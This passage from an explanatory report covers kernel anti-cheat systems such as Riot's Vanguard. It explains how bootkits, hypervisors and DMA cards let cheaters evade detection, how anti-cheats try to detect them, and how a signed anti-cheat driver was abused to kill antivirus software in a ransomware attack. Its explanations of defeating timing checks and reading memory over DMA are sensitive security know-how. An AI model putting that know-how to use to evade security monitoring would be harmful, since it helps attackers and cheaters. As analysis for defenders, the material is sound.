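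The switch was useful to people whose other software Vanguard had disabled. Some could no longer use their processor temperature monitors. The best-known case was a keyboard lighting driver. In the April 2024 */dev*, mirageofpenguins recalls that Riot's compatibility tests had missed it. Cheaters had used the driver to put their own code in the kernel of what looked like a clean Windows installation. Riot kept it blocked until the driver's developers released a corrected version.

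Neither side could settle the argument with evidence that players could check. Riot will not publish the driver's code, because cheat makers would read it too. When Engadget asked about trust, Chamberlain answered, "you should trust us because we're trying to do right by you." Vanguard continued to start with Windows on every player's PC until June 2026, when Riot made this optional on computers that meet stricter security requirements.

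### Bootkits

Vanguard's driver starts early, but other software starts before it. Windows loads its drivers in stages. Microsoft lets certified antivirus products load in the first stage, called "boot" start, while Vanguard's driver has to load in the next, called "system" start. The program that loads Windows runs before both stages.

At startup, the firmware runs the Windows boot manager, which begins copying the kernel from disk into memory. A bootkit takes control at this point. It lets the loading continue but changes the kernel's code in memory before any of it runs. Koskinas describes bootkits that switch off both PatchGuard, which watches for changes to the kernel, and the rule that every driver must have a valid signature. Windows then starts, and the cheat loads as an unsigned driver.

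In the timeline, this attack happens just before Vanguard's driver starts at 18:00. The cheater doesn't need a flawed driver, so nothing on Vanguard's list loads. Vanguard's driver runs without a break until 18:10, but on a kernel that was altered before the driver started. Its uninterrupted run shows only that nothing on the list loaded after it, so it can't be used to rule out earlier tampering.

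Koskinas puts the price of such a cheat at about $300. The buyer starts the computer from a USB stick containing a stranger's code, which has complete control of the machine and could include ransomware. Some buyers make a mistake during installation and end up with a computer that won't start, which Koskinas thinks limits sales more than security worries do. The technical defense against bootkits is Secure Boot, in which the firmware checks the boot manager's signature before running it.

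### Putting Windows inside a virtual machine

A hypervisor gives a cheat control over Windows without changing any Windows files. Under a hypervisor, the processor translates each memory address twice, first with the kernel's tables and then with the hypervisor's. Quarkslab's *A virtual journey from hardware virtualization to Hyper-V's Virtual Trust Levels* explains that the operating system cannot reach the hypervisor's tables, even from its kernel. The hypervisor therefore controls the contents of what Windows treats as physical memory.

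This can defeat the hash comparisons that anti-cheats use to find altered code. Suppose a cheat has changed one function in the kernel. The hypervisor keeps both the original and the altered copy of that piece of memory. The second set of tables leads to the original when the anti-cheat reads the function to compute its hash, so the hash is correct, but leads to the altered copy when the processor runs the function. A wallhack may not need this, because the hypervisor can read the opponents' positions directly from the game's memory.

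secret club's *BattlEye hypervisor detection* (2020) reports that most paid cheats of the time used one of two open-source projects, DdiMon and hvpp, which load a small hypervisor beneath a running copy of Windows. It attributes their popularity to kernel anti-cheats, which had severely limited older methods. Many of these hypervisors got into the kernel through a flawed driver, so a driver blocklist like Vanguard's obstructs them too.

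Karkallis and Blasco Alís (2025) tried the more complete arrangement, installing Windows and the game in a virtual machine and running their cheats outside it. In tests in 2022, the anti-cheats in Fortnite, Black Squad and Team Fortress 2 did not detect the cheats. Later, Fortnite would not start in a virtual machine. This is sensible because software inside a virtual machine cannot inspect a cheat running outside it, but it works only if the anti-cheat can detect the virtual machine.

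### Three ways to look for a hypervisor

The simplest test for a hypervisor uses CPUID, an instruction that programs run to learn the processor's make and features. Each request includes a number specifying the information wanted, and one range of numbers is reserved for hypervisors to identify themselves. On a computer without a hypervisor, a number from this range produces the same reply as a meaningless one, so a different reply shows that a hypervisor is present. But when a program runs CPUID under a hypervisor, the processor hands control to the hypervisor, which supplies the reply. A cheat's hypervisor can therefore return what the processor would have returned without it.

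The second test measures the time that detour takes. BattlEye's version, which secret club reconstructed from the program's code, read the processor's clock, ran CPUID and read the clock again. It repeated this 26,260 times and added up the differences. CPUID takes about 200 clock cycles on real hardware and up to ten times as long under a hypervisor. BattlEye's developers had left the scrambling that protects this part of their code unchanged for over a year, but replaced it the day after the researcher posted the test on Twitter.

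The hypervisor can also falsify the clock. Suppose the clock stands at 1,000,000 when the test begins, CPUID needs 200 cycles, and the detour through the hypervisor adds 1,500. An unaltered clock would then show 1,001,700. If the hypervisor subtracts its own 1,500 cycles before returning control, the anti-cheat reads 1,000,200, as it would on real hardware. secret club says that a careful developer can get within one or two cycles of the right figure. The test can also go wrong on machines without a cheat, because CPUID takes anywhere from 70 to 300 cycles depending on the processor, and Windows may interrupt the measurement.

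A better version would time CPUID and an arithmetic instruction with a different counter, one that records the cycles the processor has actually worked. The arithmetic instruction is slower than CPUID on real hardware and never involves the hypervisor. If CPUID takes longer, something is intercepting it, whatever the speed of the processor. secret club's *How anti-cheats detect system emulation* (2020) says this test should catch even very well-made hypervisors, because the second counter is much harder to falsify than the clock. A hypervisor can still falsify it, however, by intercepting requests for that counter too.

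The third approach looks for mistakes in the hypervisor's imitation of the hardware. For example, one instruction stores the location of an important system table. A real processor writes 6 bytes when it is running older 32-bit code and 10 bytes otherwise, but many small hypervisors always write 10. An anti-cheat can place a known value in the four bytes that should stay untouched, run the instruction from 32-bit code and check whether the value has changed. Another test tries to give the processor a setting that its manual forbids. Real hardware reports an error and carries on, but a badly written hypervisor applies the setting itself and crashes the whole machine. The anti-cheat can leave a marker in the crash record, but the test would also crash the machine of an honest player running such a hypervisor.

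These tests caught many cheats because sellers had copied open-source code that was written for teaching and not designed to avoid detection. Each test stops working once somebody corrects the mistake it detects. Processor makers publish manuals that specify the right behaviour in detail, and secret club's main advice to hypervisor authors is to read them. The defender has the advantage as long as new errors keep turning up, because the cheat maker has to get every detail right and the anti-cheat needs only one error. But the processor either sends each revealing operation through the hypervisor or lets the hypervisor intercept it, so a sufficiently careful author could supply the right answer to any test.

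The large anti-cheats were not making full use of this advantage in 2020. secret club found that BattlEye relied only on the timing test, which by then ran in the kernel. Easy Anti-Cheat used the same test, checked once at startup whether an instruction meant for hypervisors would work, and checked one processor setting after about half an hour of play. secret club called these checks "relatively simple to circumvent". It found more aggressive checks in the software of competitive leagues such as ESEA and FACEIT, whose players may be more willing to accept strict rules about their computers.

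### Microsoft's hypervisor

Even a perfect test for a hypervisor could not reliably identify cheaters, because Windows itself can run under one. Windows has a protection called memory integrity, which prevents unapproved code from running in the kernel. Outflank's *PatchGuard Peekaboo* (2026) explains that when this protection is on, Windows runs as a guest of Microsoft's own hypervisor, Hyper-V. The owner notices no difference. Hyper-V uses its second set of memory tables to protect the kernel's memory from a malicious driver already in the kernel, which is the opposite of how a cheat's hypervisor uses them.

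An anti-cheat that banned everyone with a hypervisor would therefore ban some of the players with the best-protected computers. On their machines, CPUID correctly reports a hypervisor and takes longer than on bare hardware. The anti-cheat has to check whether the hypervisor is Microsoft's and whether anyone has changed it.

gsmll's *HyperVenom* describes a public project that combines the two attacks. Its code runs before Windows, inserts itself into Hyper-V as Hyper-V loads, then intercepts a few events and leaves everything else to Microsoft's code. The processor's report is then genuine, and so is nearly all of the emulation. Detecting that Windows is running inside Hyper-V, which Koskinas is confident an anti-cheat can do, doesn't help much here, because Windows also runs that way on many machines without cheats. Timing might still reveal the extra work, but the anti-cheat would have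 to distinguish Hyper-V from a slightly slower Hyper-V. Stopping the code from running before Windows seems more promising.

### Vanguard comes to League of Legends

Riot brought Vanguard to League of Legends, its older and larger game, in 2024. Esports.gg's *Vanguard in League of Legends explained* (2024) gave a planned date of 17 April for the Philippines, with other countries to follow one update later. That update came out on 1 May, according to Tom's Hardware's *League of Legends adds unpopular TPM 2.0 requirement* (2024).

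Cheaters in League mostly use scripts, programs that dodge attacks and time a character's moves with inhuman precision. In the April 2024 post, mirageofpenguins estimated that in recent months up to 1 game in 15 had included a scripter or a bot, and in some regions 1 in 5. Scripters who used their programs well won about 80% of their ranked games. Bans made little difference because a new account at the level needed for ranked play cost about two dollars. Accounts were this cheap because bots leveled them by playing unattended. The existing anti-cheat, Packman, was nearly six years old and ran in user mode, and removing its protection had become almost a beginner's exercise.

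TechSpot's *League of Legends receives controversial Vanguard anti-cheat* reports that the objection to an always-running driver returned with the announcement. Riot answered that Vanguard is "not really 'running all the time'", since the driver loads with Windows and then sits idle until someone starts a Riot game. A few months later mirageofpenguins wrote that the driver does nothing before then "beyond blocking vulnerable drivers that are loaded after it", so it is not completely idle. That blocking had disabled people's keyboard lights in 2020.

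Virtual machines mattered more in League than in Valorant because the bot farms depended on them. Vanguard does not run in a virtual machine, and Windows players cannot connect to the server without Vanguard. The time bots spent in the game fell from over a million hours a day to under 5,000. Riot also deleted 3.5 million unsold bot accounts. The same policy shut out people who played League on Linux through software that imitates Windows. Riot said in a post that cheats could run outside that software, where Vanguard would not detect them, and that just over 800 people had played this way the day before.

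By the middle of 2024, a scripter appeared in about 1 ranked game in 200, and the rate had dropped below 1% for the first time in almost four years. This isn't directly comparable with the earlier figure of 1 in 15, which included bots and unranked games. These are Riot's own counts, and they include only the cheaters it detected. The fall in botting is more convincing, since a bot farm that plays a million hours a day is hard to overlook. It shows that Vanguard could keep out ordinary virtual machines, which bot farms had used because they were cheap, but not whether it could keep out hypervisors built to stay hidden.

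Some of the remaining cheaters ran old versions of macOS in virtual machines, because the Mac version of League did not yet have an equivalent of Vanguard. Riot promised to build one into the game by the end of the year. Others stayed on Windows and used bootkits. Koskinas reports that these are more popular in League than in Valorant, which, unlike League, requires Secure Boot on Windows 11.

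## What a kernel driver costs honest players, 2020 to 2026

Vanguard made cheating in League of Legends rarer, by Riot's count, but everyone who plays on Windows has to run it, including the majority who never cheated. The 2020 dispute was largely about how such a driver might affect these players. By 2026 there was more evidence of the actual effects of anti-cheat drivers.

### The rootkit comparison

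Critics often call kernel anti-cheats rootkits. In *If It Looks Like a Rootkit and Deceives Like a Rootkit*, Dorner and Klausner (2024) tested the comparison on four systems: BattlEye, Easy Anti-Cheat, Vanguard and the anti-cheat of FACEIT, a platform that runs its own ranked matches for games such as Counter-Strike. They compiled seven properties of rootkits from earlier research, gave each system one point for every property it showed, and classed any system with four or more points as "rootkit-like".

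| Property | Meaning | Systems that showed it |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Hides from other software or resists analysis | FACEIT, Vanguard |
| Virtualisation | Scrambles its own code so that outsiders cannot easily read it | All four |
| Time of execution | Starts with the operating system or before it | FACEIT, Vanguard |
| Remote access | Gives someone elsewhere control of the machine | BattlEye |
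| Information exfiltration | Sends data about the machine to a server | All four |
| Network manipulation | Hides or alters network traffic | None |
| Removability | Is hard to remove completely | FACEIT |

FACEIT scored five, Vanguard four, BattlEye three and Easy Anti-Cheat two. Flame, a rootkit that Kaspersky discovered in the Middle East in 2012, also scored five, but it shares only three of those points with FACEIT. Flame's other two are for remote access and network manipulation, while FACEIT's are for scrambling its code and starting early.

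The totals depend heavily on how the researchers counted. Scrambled code and reports to a server are standard in kernel anti-cheat, so all four systems get at least two points, and any with a driver that starts with Windows gets at least three. FACEIT got its evasion point because it looks for virtual machines and will not run in them. The researchers note that Easy Anti-Cheat also blocks games in virtual machines, but they gave it no point for this. FACEIT's point on removability is weak too. The normal Windows uninstall menu removes the program, but the researchers found no instructions for removing it completely and could not rule out leftovers. Vanguard's evasion point is better supported because its driver hides parts of memory from all other software on the machine.

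Dorner and Klausner worry about the potential for abuse, though they do not accuse any of the companies of abusing their access. Riot can disable or uninstall Vanguard remotely if someone finds a serious flaw, and an attacker who hijacked that feature might reach the kernel of players' machines. They also worry about data collection. Easy Anti-Cheat continuously sends its servers a log of the drivers and modules on a computer, whether or not it suspects the player. It also collects serial numbers and other hardware identifiers so that a ban still applies when a cheater opens a new account, but the ban can also pass to an innocent buyer of a used processor. Anyone who stole these identifiers could track or impersonate players on game servers.

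The scores come from published analyses by security researchers and cheat developers, who know far more about BattlEye than about FACEIT or Vanguard. The study did not measure how well the systems stop cheats, so it can't show whether the intrusion is worthwhile.

Someone could accept every one of Vanguard's points and still defend it, because a tool that can detect kernel cheats needs much the same powers as a rootkit. It has to run in the kernel and start early, for the same reasons Vanguard does. Readable code would help cheat makers adapt, and a cheat that could find the anti-cheat's memory could change it. Vanguard still differs from Sony's driver in its relationship with the machine's owner, because Riot announced it in advance and lets players uninstall it, whereas Sony hid its driver from the people who bought its CDs.

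This seems a good defense of the powers themselves, but not of every use of them. At the time of the study, FACEIT told players to turn off Windows' memory integrity protection. Doing so gave FACEIT a better view of certain Windows processes, including the login service LSASS, but it also made the player's computer easier to attack through a malicious driver, even outside matches. Dorner and Klausner found no instructions for restoring the settings afterwards.

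Nor do good intentions make a driver safe, because an attacker can use the powers of a badly written one.

### Genshin Impact's driver in a ransomware attack

In the last week of July 2022, criminals attacked an organisation with ransomware. According to Trend Micro's *Ransomware Actor Abuses Genshin Impact Anti-Cheat Driver to Kill Antivirus*, they switched off the organisation's properly configured antivirus software with mhyprot2, the anti-cheat driver for the popular role-playing game Genshin Impact. The attackers brought the driver with them, and it worked on machines that did not have the game.

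mhyprot2 had a flaw similar to the one in Capcom's driver. It accepted requests from programs other than the game, so an ordinary program could use it to read or change any memory on the machine, including the kernel's, or to shut down any other program. The attackers' program gave the driver a list of antivirus processes, and the driver ended them from kernel mode, where the antivirus software could not prevent it.

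By then the attackers controlled administrator accounts on the network, so they could install drivers, and Windows accepted mhyprot2 because its signature was genuine. The driver seems to have been the most reliable part of the operation. On one computer, the attackers' installer failed three times to encrypt anything but still disabled the antivirus software. Cheat makers also attack games by loading vulnerable signed drivers.

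miHoYo, the game's developer, had received a warning. The attackers used a version of the driver built in August 2020, a month before the game came out. Players soon noticed that it stayed on their computers after they uninstalled the game. A researcher, Kento Oki, published a program demonstrating what the driver allowed and reported the problem to miHoYo, which did not accept that it was a vulnerability and did not fix it.

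A fix would not have erased the copies already in circulation, as Trend Micro points out, and the same had been true of Capcom's driver. A certificate authority can revoke a certificate when thieves steal the signing key, but nobody appeared to have stolen miHoYo's key, and the certificate was still valid when Trend Micro published its report. Trend Micro advised defenders to search their networks for that exact file and to treat any unexpected installation of the driver as a probable break-in.

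The case doesn't show that every anti-cheat driver is dangerous. Riot, for example, pays researchers for the kind of report that miHoYo dismissed. But players have no practical way to tell whether a driver was carefully made before they install it. The victims in this case had even less choice, because the attack could work on computers without the game installed.

### Crashes, conflicts and firmware settings

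Everyday problems affect far more people than ransomware does, and some are deliberate restrictions. Easy Anti-Cheat won't start a game while BattlEye's driver is running, and it blocks the drivers of some Microsoft diagnostic tools. FACEIT made players disable Hyper-V, Microsoft's hypervisor, which other software may need, such as the Windows feature that runs Linux programs.

Other conflicts appear when Windows changes. TweakTown's *Windows preview update KB51224010 is reportedly crashing Battlefield 6* (25 September 2026) links crashes in Battlefield 6, Wardogs and other games with anti-cheat software to a preview update for Windows 11. A likely explanation is that anti-cheat software relies on internal details of Windows that an update can change. In that case neither the developer nor the player is at fault, and the player has to wait for Microsoft or the anti-cheat company to fix the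 problem.

The most serious complaints followed Vanguard's arrival in League of Legends in May 2024. Players reported crashes, endless restarts and "bricked", or permanently dead, computers. In a statement quoted in PC Gamer's *We have not confirmed any instance of Vanguard bricking anyone's hardware*, Riot replied that fewer than 0.03% of players had reported any problem. It said it had looked into several of the best-known cases and found that Vanguard was not the cause.

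Riot's explanation concerned the TPM, a security chip that stores keys and signs a record of what the machine has loaded. Windows 11 officially requires one, but about 0.7% of League's players had bypassed the requirement when they installed Windows. Vanguard did not allow this, so those players had to turn on the TPM in the firmware settings. On many motherboards, this prompts them to switch the firmware to a newer startup mode. Windows will not start in that mode if its disk uses the older partition format. Microsoft has a free tool that converts most such disks, but players have to know that the disk format is the problem.

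At least one player also turned on Secure Boot, which League did not require. If a graphics card's built-in software has no signature, Secure Boot stops the card from displaying anything. The owner then can't see the menu to turn Secure Boot off, and has to either connect the monitor to the processor's own graphics, if it has any, or reset the firmware by removing the motherboard's battery. One Reddit user asked, "how is a regular player supposed to understand this?"

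Riot was probably right that its driver destroyed no hardware. Vanguard cannot change firmware settings, and all the failures Riot described are reversible. But players changed those settings because Vanguard required it, and the distinction matters little to someone who cannot start the computer. The 0.03% figure also covers only players who reported a problem to Riot, so it leaves out anyone who asked a friend for help or gave up. Among a million players, 0.03% would be 300 people, while 0.7% would be 7,000 who had to change their firmware settings or stop playing. One player said the only choices were to go back to Windows 10 or buy a new PC. Riot repeated that Windows 11 players needed an active TPM.

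In the same discussion, Riot responded to many players' fear that Vanguard captures the whole screen. It said that Vanguard captures only the game's window, when it detects a possible wallhack, and that this complies with regional privacy laws, but players have to take Riot's word for this.

### Microsoft moves antivirus software out of the kernel

Antivirus companies run drivers in the kernel for many of the same reasons as anti-cheat companies. In July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike, one of these antivirus companies, crashed millions of Windows computers. Microsoft met security companies that September to discuss how to prevent a repeat. Not all of them wanted to leave the kernel. The antivirus maker ESET, quoted in Microsoft's *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024), called it "imperative that kernel access remains an option" so that security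 products can detect future threats. Anti-cheat companies make much the same case for kernel access.

Microsoft first set rules for updates, which antivirus companies have had to follow since April 2025 to keep the right to sign their drivers. According to Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), a company must send each update to a small group of machines, watch for trouble and then widen the release. In mid-2025, Microsoft also gave selected companies a test version of the Windows endpoint security platform, which lets antivirus software work from user mode, where a bug crashes the antivirus program instead of the whole computer.

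The platform became generally available on 17 November 2026. According to Microsoft's *What's next* (2026), Windows itself watches events in the kernel and reports them to the security product, which can have Windows block them. The first version covers files, running programs, the registry (where Windows keeps its settings) and the Object Manager, the part of Windows that issues handles. It therefore covers the kind of event BattlEye's driver intercepts when it removes a wallhack's permission to read the game.

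Even so, the platform has so far done little for anti-cheat. The eight products on Microsoft's adoption list, due between late 2026 and mid-2027, all protect computers against malware. CrowdStrike says it will use the platform to "augment" its kernel protection, so it isn't leaving the kernel. More fundamentally, the platform's reports come from the Windows kernel, which a cheater may have altered. An anti-cheat could do without its own driver only if it had another way to verify that the kernel was unaltered.

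Microsoft's plans for Windows leave room for anti-cheat drivers in the kernel. In *Preparing for what's next* (2025), the company announces stricter tests for signing drivers and predicts much less kernel code for printers, cameras and other common devices over the coming years. But it promises to keep supporting other companies' kernel drivers where Windows has no equivalent of its own.

Riot's developers have said they would accept having the anti-cheat start with the game. Gameland's *Microsoft may force Riot to kill Vanguard in LoL, Valorant* quotes their expectation that Windows will one day "protect its own kernel", which would make this possible for players who have turned on all the necessary features. Riot introduced this option in June 2026.

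Microsoft is now building a standard version of such a check, which it describes in *A verifiable security state with Windows baseline protection* (2026). The check covers eight protections, including Secure Boot, memory integrity and the blocking of drivers with known flaws, and a computer passes only if all eight are on. Windows enforces them from startup, and the owner can't turn one off without restarting, which is close to the guarantee Riot wanted when it made Vanguard start with Windows. A game company can request either a yes or no, or a token that is signed with the help of the computer's security chip and that the company can verify on its own server. The feature is in preview, and Microsoft plans a general release in 2027.

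Blizzard's game launcher, Battle.net, is among the first to test it. According to TechSpot's *Windows 11 will soon grade your PC's security* (2026), none of the testers has announced plans to shut out computers that fail. Many honest players' computers would fail. In 2022, Microsoft itself suggested turning off memory integrity to make games run faster. It began turning the protection on automatically in October 2026, but not on computers where the owner had turned it off by hand. Computers whose owners disabled Secure Boot to install Linux alongside Windows would also fail, and they already can't run Battlefield 6.

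### What a company can ask of its customers

Each new requirement loses an anti-cheat company some honest customers, and there may be as many of them as there are cheaters, so the company has little room to inconvenience everyone in order to stop a few. Riot's pre-Vanguard estimate was that cheating affected up to 1 League game in 15. A match has ten players, so if each affected game had one cheater, cheaters filled up to about 0.7% of the places. The TPM requirement also affected about 0.7% of players. The comparison is rough, because bots play more games than people do and some of the affected players were presumably cheating.

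How much a company can demand of its players' machines depends on who those players are. FACEIT could require a TPM and Secure Boot, and even tell players to disable parts of Windows, because its players had chosen a stricter competition and could still play the same games elsewhere. Some publishers accept losing a whole group of players, such as those on Valve's Linux-based Steam devices. A company with a large, older audience has to be more careful, and it cannot take full control of machines whose owners are free to play something else. Riot did not extend Valorant's Secure Boot requirement to League because so many League players had older PCs that had trouble with it, even though the decision left League more open to bootkits.

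## 2018 to 2026: cards that read the game's memory from outside

Kernel anti-cheats look for cheats among the software on the player's computer. From about 2018, some cheaters avoided the search by running the cheat on a second computer. They connected the two with a DMA card, which reads the gaming computer's memory directly.

Computers allow direct access to memory because ordinary devices need it. A network card, for example, writes incoming data to memory itself and then notifies the processor, which saves the processor from copying every byte. Koskinas also mentions printers, sound cards and Wi-Fi adapters. An anti-cheat could disable every device with this ability, but honest players would then lose the use of their ordinary devices too.

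### One read, from the game's memory to a second screen

kernullist's *About PCIe DMA Cheats* describes the usual equipment as a card that typically occupies a slot meant for a solid-state drive. The slot is part of PCI Express (PCIe), which connects add-in devices to the computer's processor and memory. The card contains an FPGA, a chip whose owner can rearrange its circuits by loading a new design, which cheaters call firmware. A cable connects the card to the second computer.

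In the earlier example, a defender is aiming at a corner and a runner is hidden behind it. The game stores the runner's position as three 4-byte numbers, starting at virtual address 5,000,120. (Real addresses are usually longer.) The cheat's developer found where the game stores positions by reverse-engineering a copy of the game.

1. The card can request only physical addresses, so the second computer first has to translate. Processors manage memory in pages of 4,096 bytes, and address 5,000,120 is byte 3,000 of virtual page 1,220.
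2. The processor's translation tables are themselves in memory, where the card can read them. In this example, they lead from virtual page 1,220 to physical page 800,000. The second computer multiplies 800,000 by 4,096, adds 3,000 and gets physical address 3,276,803,000.
3. The card sends a request over PCIe for the 12 bytes at that address. The request includes the card's own identifier, so that the reply can find its way back.
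4. The memory controller, the circuit that operates the memory chips, returns the 12 bytes. No program on the gaming computer takes part.
5. The card passes the bytes to the second computer, which draws the runner as a dot on a map on its own screen. Koskinas calls this a radar cheat.

The second computer can also aim for the player by sending mouse movements through a USB device plugged into the gaming computer.

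Most of the earlier checks find nothing because the cheat doesn't run on the gaming computer. The card never requests a handle to the game, so BattlEye's driver has no handle to strip of permissions. It leaves the game's code unchanged, so the hashes stay the same. It also needs no driver of its own, so Vanguard finds nothing on its blocklist even if it runs continuously from startup until the match. Windows registers the card only as another attached device.

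### From memory forensics to cheating

The method came from security research. Ulf Frisk wrote PCILeech, software that uses such cards to read and write another computer's memory, and demonstrated it at a hacker conference in Germany in December 2017. Investigators use these tools to study malware, which can falsify what an infected computer reports about itself but has much more trouble falsifying what another computer reads directly from its memory. Cheaters wanted the same advantage over anti-cheat software.

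Even driver developers found the idea odd at first. In Viscarola and Bassov's forum discussion *Detecting PCIe DMA based cheating hardware in online games*, Anton Bassov asks how a card can start reading memory if nothing on the computer has instructed it to. The instructions come through the cable, and a card with its own processor could even generate them. Bassov concludes that software on the gaming computer would have great difficulty preventing this.

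Peter Viscarola, a driver specialist at OSR, replied that his field had long considered such attacks uninteresting because the attacker has to open the case and insert a card. "If you let people do that, well, good luck," he wrote. The attacks became a practical worry with Thunderbolt, an external connector that lets someone attach a PCIe device to an unattended computer in seconds. In response, Windows enables a new Thunderbolt device only when a user is logged in and active and the IOMMU restricts the device. That rule protects a computer whose user is away, but it doesn't stop a cheater, who is the logged-in user.

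### Cards that imitate ordinary devices

Windows reads a PCIe device's manufacturer, model and features from a block of data called its configuration space. These details made the first cards that cheaters used, such as the PCIeScreamer, easy to recognise. ESEA, the competitive league with a strict anti-cheat, wrote that one such card was losing popularity because its owners could not easily change its identifiers. ESEA claimed to detect other cards, whether or not they posed as legitimate devices, but said only that it used "more sophisticated methods".

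A card can get past a simple blocklist by copying the manufacturer and model numbers of another device, such as a network adapter. The anti-cheat then has to test whether the card resembles that adapter in other ways. Viscarola suggested comparing the device's list of features and the number and size of the memory windows through which the processor communicates with it, but warned that such comparisons would have limited accuracy.

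kernullist gives many more possible signs:

- **Window size.** If the real adapter uses a window of 4 kilobytes and the card has one of 64, a single query exposes the difference.
- **Connection width.** A graphics card normally uses many parallel data lanes. A device that claims to be one but uses a single lane is suspicious.
- **Error records.** Real devices of a given type log small transmission errors at a typical rate, so a device that never logs any may be a copy.
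- **Power saving.** A device may advertise a low-power state and then never enter it, however little it has to do.

Imitating a genuine device perfectly is difficult because the card's maker fully controls only the content of the messages it sends. The layers below, which handle the electrical signals and resend damaged messages, still behave like those of an FPGA. But to detect the difference, the anti-cheat company needs reliable measurements of the genuine device, and these depend on the motherboard. For example, an honest player's graphics card may be using one lane because the only free slot had one. Some of the most revealing measurements also require laboratory equipment. Windows restricts direct access to the configuration space, and an anti-cheat driver that bypasses the approved route can crash some secure machines.

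As with hypervisors, each test works only until the sellers of card firmware fix the mistake it detects. An IOMMU avoids much of this problem because it can block a read without determining what the card really is.

### The same read with the IOMMU switched on

The IOMMU sits between the computer's devices and its memory. Once active, it treats every address in a device's request as virtual rather than physical and looks it up in a translation table that Windows maintains for that device. If the table has no suitable entry, the request fails.

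Suppose the cheater's card is posing as a network adapter. Windows has given the adapter a table with entries for only the few pages that hold incoming and outgoing network data. When the second computer again tries to read the runner's position, it fails at step 2 because the processor's translation tables are not among those pages.

Suppose it has obtained the correct physical address anyway. The card requests 12 bytes at 3,276,803,000, as before. The IOMMU identifies the card from the request, opens the card's table and looks for page 800,000. It finds no entry, so it blocks the read and signals a fault. The card receives no coordinates, so the map on the second screen stays empty. Even if the table contained an entry for page 800,000, it would lead to a page of network data, because the numbers in the card's table have no fixed relation to physical addresses.

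An IOMMU also stops the card from searching memory for the game. Without one, as Viscarola explains, the card can start at address zero and copy everything until memory runs out. With one, the first read, at address zero, fails, and the card has no list of addresses that would work.

Koskinas says Riot uses this protection to stop devices from reading the game's memory. A card that tries triggers a hardware fault, and the cheater sees a black screen.

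### Where the IOMMU leaves gaps

The IOMMU gives no protection when it is off, and for years many computers shipped with it off. Most new machines have it on, but a cheater can still turn it off in the firmware settings. Only the game company can penalize this, by refusing to let the computer join a match.

Some legitimate devices also stop working when the protection is on. A device's driver has to support remapping, which means it must get addresses from Windows that are valid in the device's table instead of giving the device physical addresses. In *Blue Sreen with DRIVER_VERIFIER_DMA_VIOLATION (e6) of our PCIe NDIS Adapter*, another post on the driver forum, a German developer reports that the company's network adapter had worked for several years. On new motherboards that enabled the protection by default, Windows crashed at startup with the message "IOMMU detected DMA violation". The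 driver had presumably given the adapter an address that wasn't in its table.

Koskinas says a good percentage of players still use a few devices whose drivers lack this support. Riot cannot fully enforce the IOMMU for these devices without breaking them, so it has to tolerate some gaps.

A DMA card can exploit such a gap by imitating one of these devices. Windows decides what memory a device may access partly from the identity the device reports and the driver it uses. If the genuine device needs an exception, a convincing copy may receive the same exception and be able to read the game's memory. A copy of a well-supported device gains much less, because its table maps only that device's own data. Imitating a device remains useful to cheaters even when the IOMMU is active, so anti-cheats still have to check whether a device is genuine.

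Another weakness is that the IOMMU chooses a table by the identifier in each request. kernullist warns that if the surrounding hardware doesn't check this identifier, a malicious device may be able to use another device's permissions. PCIe also lets some devices keep copies of their own translations and mark requests as already translated, and the IOMMU may pass such requests through. The table offers real protection only if the identifier checks and the handling of already translated requests are both configured carefully.

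*DMAArmor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes finer control through hardware that sits between a device and the computer and inspects every message. A kernel module supplies the length of time each piece of memory should be available, so the hardware can block reads that come too early or too late. This could help a computer owner who distrusts a device, but it would do little for a game company, because a cheater could remove the hardware.

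Windows maintains the IOMMU's tables, so the protection also depends on the kernel. A cheat that already controls the kernel could add entries that give the card access to the game's memory. Memory is more vulnerable before Windows starts, when the firmware alone is responsible for the IOMMU.

### Motherboards that left memory open during startup

In 2025, Nick Peterson and Mohamed Al-Sharifi of Riot Games discovered that the firmware on many motherboards failed to protect memory early in startup. The boards had a setting called "Pre-Boot DMA Protection", which was supposed to activate the IOMMU before a device could tamper with memory. The firmware reported to Windows that the protection was active, but it had not set up the IOMMU correctly.

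In principle, a DMA card could write to memory as well as read it during the interval before the IOMMU becomes active. The card receives power when the computer starts and can place code in memory before Windows loads. Windows then takes control of the IOMMU and blocks the card's access to memory, but the code is already there and can hide before Vanguard starts.

The result resembles a bootkit, except that no files are altered. Secure Boot does not prevent it, because the card can change the boot software in memory after the signature check. The owner could therefore be running a compromised kernel even with Secure Boot and DMA protection switched on and Windows reporting both as active.

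Al-Sharifi wrote that if the flaw had gone unnoticed, it would have "completely nullified" every existing technique for detecting or preventing DMA cheats, including those of other companies. That is a fair description of checks that run on the player's computer, because code injected before Windows loaded could falsify the results of any test an anti-cheat driver later ran, including tests of the card's identity. Analysis on the game's server would still work. Al-Sharifi gave no figure for how many cheaters had used the flaw.

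Riot's researchers worked with the manufacturers and Taiwan's computer emergency team before publishing. The CERT Coordination Center, which coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, published the official account, *Vulnerability in UEFI firmware modules prevents IOMMU initialization on some UEFI-based motherboards* (2025), on 17 December. The note gives 14 August as the date of the first notices to four motherboard makers. Riot's post followed on 18 December, according to Sheep Esports.

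| Manufacturer | Flaw's catalogue number | Details of the affected boards and the fix |
|---|---|---|
| ASUS | CVE-2025-11901 | Boards with any of 13 Intel chipsets, from the Z490 to the W790. Owners must update the firmware and set DMA protection to "Enable with Full Protection". |
| Gigabyte | CVE-2025-14302 | Updates for boards with Intel's 600, 700 and 800 series and AMD's 600, 800 and TRX50 platforms. |
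| MSI | CVE-2025-14303 | Firmware updates, announced in the company's own advisory. |
| ASRock | CVE-2025-14304 | Firmware updates, announced in the company's own advisory. |

The fault was in the motherboards' firmware, not the processors. Intel and AMD both reported that they were unaffected, although boards for both companies' processors needed updates. American Megatrends, which supplies firmware to many manufacturers, said the problem was outside its code. The server maker Supermicro was also unaffected. Koskinas later described the flaw as affecting "all major motherboard manufacturers", which goes further than the official note. When the center last revised the note on 22 December, it listed four of the 24 companies as affected, six as unaffected and 14, including Dell, HP and Lenovo, as unknown.

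Gigabyte rated the flaw 6.8 out of 10, a medium severity. An attack could do serious damage, but the score is lower because the attacker needs physical access to the computer. This makes sense for most people, who are unlikely to face an intruder with a DMA card, but less sense for a game company, because its attacker owns the computer.

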